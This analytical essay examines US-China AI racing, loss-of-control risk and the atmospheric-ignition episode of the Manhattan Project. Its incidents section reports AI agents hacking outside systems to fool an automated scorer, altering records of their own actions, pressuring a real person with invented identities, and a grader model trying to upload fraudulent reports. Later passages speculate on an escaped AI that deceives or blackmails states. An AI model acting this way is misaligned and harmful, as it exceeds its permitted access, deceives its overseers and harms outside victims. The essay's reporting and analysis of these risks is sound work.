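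The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, players who were ahead took fewer risks, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead took slightly more risks. These results only weakly support the formal models in which whoever is behind gambles.

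The experiment involves a race but no common danger, because a player's unsafe moves put only that player at risk. If anything, this should have encouraged caution, since no one could shift part of the danger onto a rival. The frequent unsafe play is therefore a bad sign for races in which the danger is shared. But with no shared danger, players had no reason to consider stopping together, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a danger would lead them to try.

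### Language models as players

Huynh and colleagues replaced the students in the collective-risk game with five language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and ran 3,950 games. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. However, four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could do no good, so the payments may not reflect prudence. Several models could correctly identify which choice had the higher average payoff, yet their payments hardly changed.

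The wording explains part of this. The basic instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only a player's own cash mattered, most models paid less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high. The type of model matters too. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in a related game. Huynh and colleagues also describe a study of a simulated AI race in which models could recall the rules correctly but still be bad at working out expected payoffs.

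Such games are useful for anyone who plans to let AI agents negotiate or manage shared resources, but they are not evidence about how governments respond to danger. The models have no savings to lose and no country to defend, and a model that pays the same whether disaster is impossible or nearly certain isn't responding to the danger. One result does apply to states, because it depends only on arithmetic. A group on course to pay exactly the target often failed when one member stopped paying in the last round, while a group that had paid extra could absorb the loss. An agreement between states would also be safer if it set its limits well short of where they thought the danger began.

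### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

War games include factors that laboratory experiments leave out, such as spies, armies and elections. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play.

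Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of its own invention and divides its research effort, and it can keep either secret. Each team has its own ways to win, but in some outcomes everybody loses. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the AI is safe.

Cooperation was rare, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how often it happened. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one important party usually broke those agreements. Races often led to last-minute talks that failed to satisfy both states. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. The games that went well almost always involved coordination. Players who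 paused before reaching the most advanced AI often avoided catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect such pauses are less realistic.

The most worrying result is that no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team that chance in almost every game. Many of these players knew the dangers well and had spent the game warning others about them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that real companies have since been a little more careful, but that model was not expected to decide a race between superpowers.

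The 43 games cannot be treated as 43 trials of what the United States and China would do. Three of the four co-authors designed the game, ran the sessions and interpreted the results. They built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. When states reached an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given some of them the idea. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory.

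The players were also unusual. They came from student groups, university courses, think tanks, AI companies and conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. No in-person session took place in China. Players representing Beijing tended to take safety seriously and to behave more predictably than those representing Washington, but this mostly shows how educated Europeans and Americans imagine the Chinese government. Real officials would know their own institutions better, but they too would lose nothing by launching a missile in a game. Once they knew the last turn had come, they would also have no future relationship to protect.

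The games are more informative about why players fought. States that fell behind attacked because they feared living permanently under the winner's rules, sometimes even when the leader had worked hard on safety and done it well. A country that solved alignment alone could still face a war if it could not convince its rival that it would respect the rival's independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that rivals would often need an agreement to respect each other's independence, whichever side won the race. They also recognized that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. If China promised to let Western states build their own systems and then won, a safeguard would have to stop it from breaking that promise, and the two sides would have to build and inspect the safeguard together, inside their most secret projects.

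## Whether loss of control would harm every state alike

A loss of control could mean anything from a break-in at one company to the end of humanity, but most of the models and games above assume a disaster that would ruin every player. Governments' interests overlap much less at the milder end of that range.

### Four degrees of harm

| Outcome | Who suffers | Who might profit | Shared interest in restraint |
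|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into outside systems | Individual companies and agencies, sometimes abroad | The developer's competitors, and spies who copy the technique | Weak |
| A failure cripples infrastructure in some countries | The countries that rely on the failed systems, and their trading partners | A rival that escapes the damage | Depends on who expects the damage |
| People permanently lose authority over AI | Eventually everyone | For a time, whoever owns or sells the systems | Strong, if leaders expect no exceptions |
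| Extinction | Everyone | Nobody | Strongest |

In the earlier worked example, winning the race was worth 1 to a state and a disaster cost it 10, so racing alone stopped being worthwhile at a risk of about 9%. If the disaster were a crippled power grid that cost only 2, that threshold would rise to about 33%. If the disaster were extinction and cost 100, it would fall to about 1%. A break-in that cost 0.1 and left the state's lead intact would not deter the state from racing, even if it were certain.

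The location of infrastructure damage matters as much as its size. Suppose an accident in state A's laboratories would do 10 units of harm to A but only 2 to state B, because B's power grid runs on different software. If the risk of an accident is 10%, the expected harm from A's project is 1 unit for A and 0.2 for B. B then has little reason to make sacrifices in return for A's restraint, and if the accident forced A out of the race, B might even end up better off.

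But B would still have some reason to worry, because A might think that B had attacked it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 might help them give that assurance without slowing any laboratory's work.

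Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind for that channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to notify the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

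People could lose control of AI without any AI seizing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes companies that hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people no longer have the skills to take the work back and cannot switch the systems off without losing their livelihoods. Each step benefits whoever takes it, even though nobody wants the result. A government that refused to automate would fall behind long before anyone lost control, so a shared interest in avoiding the outcome may do little to stop the steps that lead to it.

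Human extinction would leave no state to benefit from it, but governments can still disagree about how likely it is and who should pay to prevent it. They can't settle the disagreement from experience, because neither of the two worst outcomes has happened. The disclosed accidents of 2026 all rank at or near the bottom of the severity scale.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times in 2026, mostly while their developers were testing or training them. The dates below come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and, for Hugging Face, from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

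| Developer | Who was on the receiving end | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June | Australia's prime minister made it public on 24 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, with the attack at its height on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so on 21 July |
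| Anthropic | Three organisations, during tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | One company, during a test | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, during a test in May | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic | A real software maintainer, during a British government test in the summer | Anthropic disclosed it on 23 October |

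OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test in which some problems may have been impossible. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. On 17 July, Forlini reports, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

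The Medicare case is the clearest example of harm across a border, because an agent from OpenAI, an American company, entered an Australian government portal. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter article sceptical about the importance of these incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

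The British test comes closest to an actual loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model instead targeted a real person outside the simulation, inventing identities to press that person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from this attack, even after telling it that real people were involved. People struggled to redirect the system for a while, but nothing in the Associated Press account suggests that they could not have shut it down.

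There were many smaller cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* reports that OpenAI notified dozens of third parties whose systems its models might have affected.

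An accident in one country's laboratory can reach another country, and the victim may find out before the developer does. But this gives Beijing little selfish reason for restraint, because most of the victims named so far are American or belong to American allies. A Chinese official could just as well conclude that the United States is the careless one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, Chinese diplomats argue that American companies are driving the most dangerous advances.

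The record may also be lopsided because American companies disclose more. In AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Chan says Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". AFP also describes a report that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some unintended browsing but found no evidence of deliberate targeting.

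Other attacks in late 2026 look similar but were misuse. In November the Canadian government discovered a breach of its online export permit system that affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. Officials suspect attackers who used AI tools. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) adds that hackers linked to China and North Korea use the same largely autonomous software that investigators reportedly found in an attack on the European Commission. A government may be reluctant to limit agents that its own hackers use to break into foreign systems.

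None of this shows that a global disaster is likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test result, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Several of the break-ins happened because somebody had set up a test wrongly, and the known damage was small. No disclosed incident came close to endangering every state, which would require a system to keep going after people noticed it, survive their attempts to stop it and do damage that no country could contain.

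The frequency of these incidents, whether high or low, is also a poor guide to the probability of extinction. Anthropic found three in 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. AI Central compares press coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, which are rare but dominate the news. The comparison is fair for break-ins but not for extinction. A low crash rate is reassuring because a plane crash kills only the people in its path, whereas extinction could happen only once and nobody could calculate a rate for it.

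### Why some states are more exposed than others

A loss of control would most likely begin where the most advanced systems run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* put the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of AI computing power, at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. American networks would therefore probably be among the first an escaped system reached. But the United States could also send people to the data centre to cut the power, which Australia could not have done to stop OpenAI's agents.

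Relying on AI may expose a country to more harm than building it. A country whose hospitals, banks and ports run on AI would suffer if the systems failed or had to be turned off. The Los Angeles Times notes that China publicly puts more emphasis on spreading AI through its economy than on frontier research. That strategy could make it very vulnerable to a failure even if American companies kept the lead. A poor country with few AI services would probably come through an infrastructure failure better than China or the United States, but its low reliance on AI would not protect it from an engineered disease.

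Estimates of how far a country could isolate itself are mostly guesswork. China already filters its international internet traffic and might be able to disconnect faster than the United States. Disconnecting would help against an agent that spreads over the internet, but it would also interrupt trade and payments, and it would not stop copies already running inside the country. The government would also have to act in time. OpenAI took about a week after the height of the Hugging Face attack to discover that its own agents were responsible.

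The same problem is harder for armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government could not remove AI from its military without endangering its security, because a force without it would be no match for its rivals. The more a state automated its forces, therefore, the more it would have to lose from a malfunction and the less free it would be to switch the systems off. Its neighbours would also have reason to worry, since a malfunction in automated defences could start a war. Even a government that kept its own forces under close human control would be exposed to its rival's carelessness.

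A state's type of regime affects what its leaders regard as a disaster. China's spy chief warned in September 2026 that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An agent that spread banned information or helped people to organise might hardly trouble a democracy's leaders, but it could frighten the Party as much as damage to the power grid would. Beijing might therefore be alarmed by milder losses of control than Washington would. But Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times it would be a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would see this as a matter for international negotiation. Beijing could instead respond by tightening control at home.

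States with no advanced AI of their own are in the worst position, because they share the danger but have no chance of winning the race and no say in how others conduct it. A few are trying to gain some influence. After the Medicare breach, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted Australia's security agencies to see new models early as a condition of letting companies train them in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the government announced plans for mandatory safety requirements.

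The committee's final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises, also suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the same requirements through a network of national AI safety institutes. This might work with companies that want Australian customers or data centres, but it would give Australia no influence over a secret military project or a laboratory that does no business there.

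These differences between states weaken the shared-interest argument most for harms of moderate severity, where a government can hope that its own country will suffer little. They matter least for extinction, because having fewer data centres or a better firewall would not protect a country for long.

### A system that takes sides

A misaligned system might be less hostile to some states than to others if they were more useful to it. There is no direct evidence on this, so the following is speculation. An escaped system would need electricity, chips and protection from people trying to shut it down. In return, it could offer a government new weapons or intelligence about its rivals. A government that was losing the race would have the strongest reason to accept.

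Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. The conquest also shows how a newcomer can exploit local rivalries. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, a rival state, and the Tlaxcalans ended up under Spanish rule as well. A government that sheltered a misaligned AI might likewise benefit for some years and then be unable to overrule the system.

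A system could also set states against each other, for instance by forging evidence that one was about to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped AI that reads private communications and blackmails its opponents, and separately discuss AI deceptions that could confuse an enemy in wartime. The 2026 incidents showed some of the necessary skills on a small scale. Mythos 5 invented people to apply pressure, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own actions. Deceiving two intelligence services at once would be far harder, but during a crisis each might already be inclined to believe the worst of the other.

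In a less dramatic case, an AI system trained to defend its builders' country might pursue that aim in ways they never intended, and most of the early harm might fall on the country's rival. The builders could then be slow to call this a loss of control. Each government might even hope that if its own AI went wrong, the result would favour its country.

The rival would want to stop such a project whether or not its builders controlled it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that states would threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, since both success and failure would endanger them. But wanting to stop a rival's project is different from wanting to stop one's own, so a danger common to both states could lead to mutual sabotage as easily as to mutual restraint.

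### Doubts that it could be global

AI depends on physical equipment, which is one reason to doubt that loss of control could threaten every state. The United States and China together accounted for about 90% of GPU cluster performance, so their governments could in principle turn off most of the hardware that the largest systems need. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an escaped system could copy itself to scattered data centres and steal money to pay for more. People would also have to notice the escape first and agree to accept the losses from a shutdown.

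The reply is more convincing about the future than the present. Today's most advanced systems need a lot of specialised hardware, and a copy made to run on ordinary computers would be slower or less capable. If better algorithms eventually allow superintelligence to run on widely available machines, as Rendall and colleagues expect, turning off a few hundred data centres would no longer be enough to stop it.

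The ability to break into computers is also far short of the ability to ruin every country. In the simplest route that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an AI takes over humanoid robots and uses them to spread engineered diseases, but they concede that such robots are still rudimentary. Perhaps an AI could persuade or pay people to help instead. Diseases reproduce themselves, so a small release could cross every border. Killing everyone would be much harder than killing very many people, because some live in remote places. But a pandemic that destroyed every major government would be enough for the shared-interest argument, even if it left survivors.

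A sceptic can add that many things would have to go wrong together. An AI might have to escape unnoticed, copy itself, acquire dangerous means, defeat the countermeasures and reach every region. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all five would be about 3%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they may understate the danger, because a system capable of the first four steps would probably be good at the fifth. Even 3% is above the limit of about 1% in the worked example when extinction is counted as a loss of 100.

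Others think ordinary security work will deal with the problem. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said controlling rogue agents was probably "as simple as engineering", according to Big Technology. Some critics blame the incidents on the companies' security lapses. They may well be right about the causes, but companies under pressure to hurry can keep making such mistakes. In early October, months after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model meant to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on its findings.

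Smaller disasters might also frighten governments into acting before a global one. The Medicare breach had some of this effect in Australia, though it did little damage. Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think AI could soon do AI research by itself. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and the time between a frightening accident and an uncontrollable system could be too short for negotiations. They call loss of control "highly likely" if people let such a process run at full speed, but they give no calculation for this.

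The best reply to the doubters applies only to those who count on superintelligence to overpower a rival. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* points out that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would not need a human operator. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, anyone counting on such power cannot also assume that an accident would stay local. A government that expects only modest military gains from AI can consistently make that assumption. The Los Angeles Times describes current systems as nowhere close to superintelligence, so only systems much more capable than those that broke into Hugging Face could provide evidence that would change such a government's mind.

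## The atmospheric ignition question in the Manhattan Project

In 1942 a few physicists working on the American atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the air or the sea and kill everyone on earth. They were trying to build the bomb before Germany did, but the disaster would have killed Germans and Americans alike. People who worry about AI often cite the episode as a precedent, though some of its best-known details are doubtful.

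### Teller's question

Edward Teller raised the question that summer in Berkeley, at a meeting of about eight physicists. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller also wanted to use its heat to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy. He asked whether the heat could also fuse the nitrogen in the air. That would release more heat, which might make the next layer of air fuse, and so on around the planet. The hydrogen in sea water raised a similar worry.

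Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a 1991 interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of Los Alamos, called atmospheric ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how often two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". He thought his calculation quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he returned.

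Compton was a good person to ask, because he was the leading expert on how very hot air loses its heat. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that Compton met Oppenheimer's train and drove him to a holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton recalled in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed experiments to be sure. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe's estimate could not completely rule out a disaster. Wiescher writes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that secret experiments at the University of Notre Dame later confirmed Compton's estimates of the heat loss.

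At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski. The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished. LA-602 probably resembles the wartime reasoning, but it can't prove what anyone knew before the test.

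Shortly before Trinity, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi was joking to relieve the tension and never believed it could happen. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, later wrote that Fermi had not accepted Bethe's assurance that this was impossible. Bethe worried only that a part he had helped design might fail. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was startled by how long the flash lasted and thought for a moment that the air had ignited.

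### Why the air does not burn

A fire spreads when burning gives the surrounding fuel more heat than that fuel loses. LA-602 applied the same test to air. The physicists worried most about a reaction that turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. But the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so most of the energy escapes before it can heat the air nearby.

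Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a safety factor, the rate at which hot air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion supplies it. If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Because they didn't know the real rate of fusion, they exaggerated it, and in their most pessimistic version, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they met. Even then the safety factor stayed above 1, but it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 10 million electronvolts. In a passage of their report that Wiescher quotes, they called this "the disquieting feature".

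The narrow safety factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. An atomic bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees, according to Bethe's (1946) article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. At that temperature nitrogen hardly fuses at all. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes LA-602 on two further obstacles. Heating enough air would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball that large the X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry away even more energy.

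Bethe's article also pointed to stars, which contain the same elements as air and water. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 times hotter than the air around an atomic bomb, by his figures, yet even its fastest reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. A star can sustain these reactions because radiation escapes very slowly from its interior. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, since nobody had measured the temperature inside a star.

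LA-602 ended more cautiously than Bethe's article, conceding that its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and calling further work "highly desirable". Much bigger bombs were in development, so in the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. For security reasons, nobody told Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, why the government wanted them. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, as Wiescher and Langanke explain.

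The government asked for another check in 1975, after a magazine letter revived the fear. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported the results in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). Four years later, Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood worked out the conditions needed to ignite the oceans.

| Calculation | Assumptions | Result |
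|---|---|---|
| LA-602, air | Nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they meet | Air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it |
| Livermore 1975, air | A 375-megaton bomb, and fusion rates far above the measured ones | Burning stops after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy |
| Livermore 1975, sea | A 500-megaton bomb, and over 100 times the real share of deuterium | Later burning adds 0.006%, then stops |
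| Weaver and Wood 1979, sea | 20 times the real share of deuterium | Ignition needs a bomb of 20 million megatons |

The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons. Batzel wrote that Livermore knew of no way to reach even 10% of the temperature needed to ignite nitrogen.

### Three in a million

The number that people most often attach to the case comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck. In 1959 she described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science reprints the passage. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, a slip that makes the risk nine times smaller.)

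Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's figure in the 1975 letter, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might still burn the atmosphere and the oceans. Bethe replied that no such probability had ever existed, because ignition was "simply impossible", and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Compton had died in 1962 and Buck in 1973, so neither could respond. In 1991 Bethe suggested that Compton had stayed afraid because he never saw the calculations that settled the matter. That explanation is somewhat hard to reconcile with Wiescher's account, in which Compton himself estimated how fast a fireball would lose heat.

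There are better reasons to doubt that the limit existed. It appeared in print fourteen years after the test, at second hand. Neither Bethe's 1946 article nor LA-602 gives a probability of ignition. A safety factor compares two flows of energy. Converting it into a probability of disaster would require estimating how likely the physics was to be wrong, which neither document attempts. The limit is also hard to reconcile with Compton's statement, quoted in the same article by Buck, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Someone who meant this literally would not have accepted any risk, even three in a million.

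Bethe later expressed somewhat more certainty than what he knew in 1942 supported. He had found ignition incredibly unlikely but not impossible, and the measurements that removed the remaining doubt came later. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the test had required physicists to extrapolate further from what they knew. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. The wartime evidence suggests that the people who had done the calculations were very confident, with a little doubt, but it doesn't support the story that they agreed on an acceptable risk.

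Such a limit would also have been less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

### What the rivalry did

Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on because they feared a German bomb. Oppenheimer still took the ignition question to his superior at once, and the project found theorists to work on it. This was easy because a few people could do the calculations while everyone else kept building the bomb. Nobody had to choose between ruling out ignition and winning the race, so we can't tell from this case how long a delay they would have accepted if the answer had remained unclear.

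Very few people took part in the decision. Conant had at least heard the idea as a joke, but Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever brought it to civilian leaders. The accounts by Horgan, Inside Science, and Wiescher and Langanke describe no consultation with Britain, which had scientists at Los Alamos, or with the Soviet Union, also an ally. President Truman first mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin on 24 July 1945, eight days after the test.

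Germany surrendered in early May 1945, about ten weeks before Trinity. This did not change the ignition question for Bethe, who was certain that the bomb would not ignite the air. If Buck's story was true, it should have mattered to Compton, who would have been accepting a small chance of ending the world in order to avoid a Nazi victory. The war with Japan continued, but the fear of losing a race to the bomb had gone. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered the risk. It seems more likely that the supposed limit had never affected any decision than that the project was carried on by its own momentum.

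The Germans had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Hitler, according to Speer, was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth under his rule might become "a glowing star". Germany had largely abandoned the attempt to build a bomb by 1942, mostly for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science, which quotes the passage, although some people have used it to claim that Hitler gave up the bomb to save the planet. Speer was writing decades later, when he had a reputation to repair, and the fear he described, of a fission reaction that might not stop, was different from Teller's.

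The United States and Germany had separately asked whether a nuclear reaction might destroy the world, and neither told the other. If Bethe had calculated that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the United States would have had a selfish reason to warn Germany, since a German bomb would have killed Americans wherever it exploded. The warning would have revealed the American project, and Hitler might have taken it for a trick. But German physicists could have repeated the calculation, so the two sides could have agreed about the danger without trusting each other.

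### Castle Bravo

American weapons physicists were sometimes wrong when they were confident. On 1 March 1954 they exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of six megatons and got 15, according to a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's *1950* (1950), an article about the hydrogen bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites a newspaper report from that April that put the expected yield at four to six megatons and the actual yield at about 14.

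The designers had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke it up and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

An overlooked reaction could have invalidated the ignition calculation. But Bravo's designers were predicting the most likely yield, so they could well have erred in either direction. LA-602 and the Livermore study asked whether the air would burn even if the physicists had badly underestimated the danger at several points. The conclusion of such a calculation can still hold despite mistakes that would make a prediction wrong. Safety cases for AI systems should take the same approach wherever possible.

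A calculation that finds no risk can still be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and that a mistake would leave a 1% chance of disaster. The remaining risk is then one in 100,000, or ten in a million, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Arguments that don't share the calculation's assumptions can reduce the risk further. For ignition, these eventually came from laboratory measurements, the behaviour of stars, and the difficulty of getting a hydrogen bomb to fuse even its own fuel.

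### How far the precedent fits AI

Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. If such a program were secret, a few insiders would again have to judge a danger to everyone, and competition with a rival would give them a reason to hurry.

Outsiders could object only after the war. In March 1946, as the Navy prepared to test atomic bombs at sea, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. He worried more that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. Bethe published an article that month answering the many scientists who had written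 to him with similar fears, but the fuller analysis in LA-602 stayed secret until 1973.

The question about AI is much harder. The physicists could write down what would have to happen for the air to burn, and they knew which numbers they needed to measure, but nobody has an equation for losing control of an AI system. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. The most advanced AI systems can also often detect when they are being tested, a difficulty the physicists did not face with nitrogen.

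Experts also disagree far more about AI. Only a few of the wartime physicists are known to have kept doubts after seeing Bethe's calculation. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an extinction-scale disaster at 10% or more, over 30,000 times the risk that Compton supposedly refused to exceed. These estimates are opinions and may be far too high, but a government can't dismiss them by pointing out that the atmosphere never caught fire, because the fear of ignition went away only when physicists showed why it wouldn't happen.

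Most of the scientists who had done the ignition calculations didn't think they were gambling with everyone's lives, so the case doesn't show that scientists will knowingly take that gamble to win a race. It is also weak evidence about what a government would do if its own experts told it the danger was real.

The Trinity test also had a set date, so the physicists could finish their calculations before the danger arose. AI has no equivalent moment, because many companies keep releasing new systems, each a little more capable than the last. Bethe suggested a rule that suits this situation better. He thought that any conceivable improvement to the bomb would probably be safe, but he still called a new, detailed check "absolutely essential" before each test of an improved design. For AI, some of these checks would have to come before or during training, not just before release.

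### The Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed with three of his students that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant". This is the probability that people would lose control of a very powerful AI system. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90%. He hoped that similar results from several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

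Tegmark and his students used four games to study whether a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one. One game involved finding a flaw that the stronger system had hidden in computer code. They rated the systems much as chess players are rated. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. When the stronger system had that lead, supervision worked 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game.

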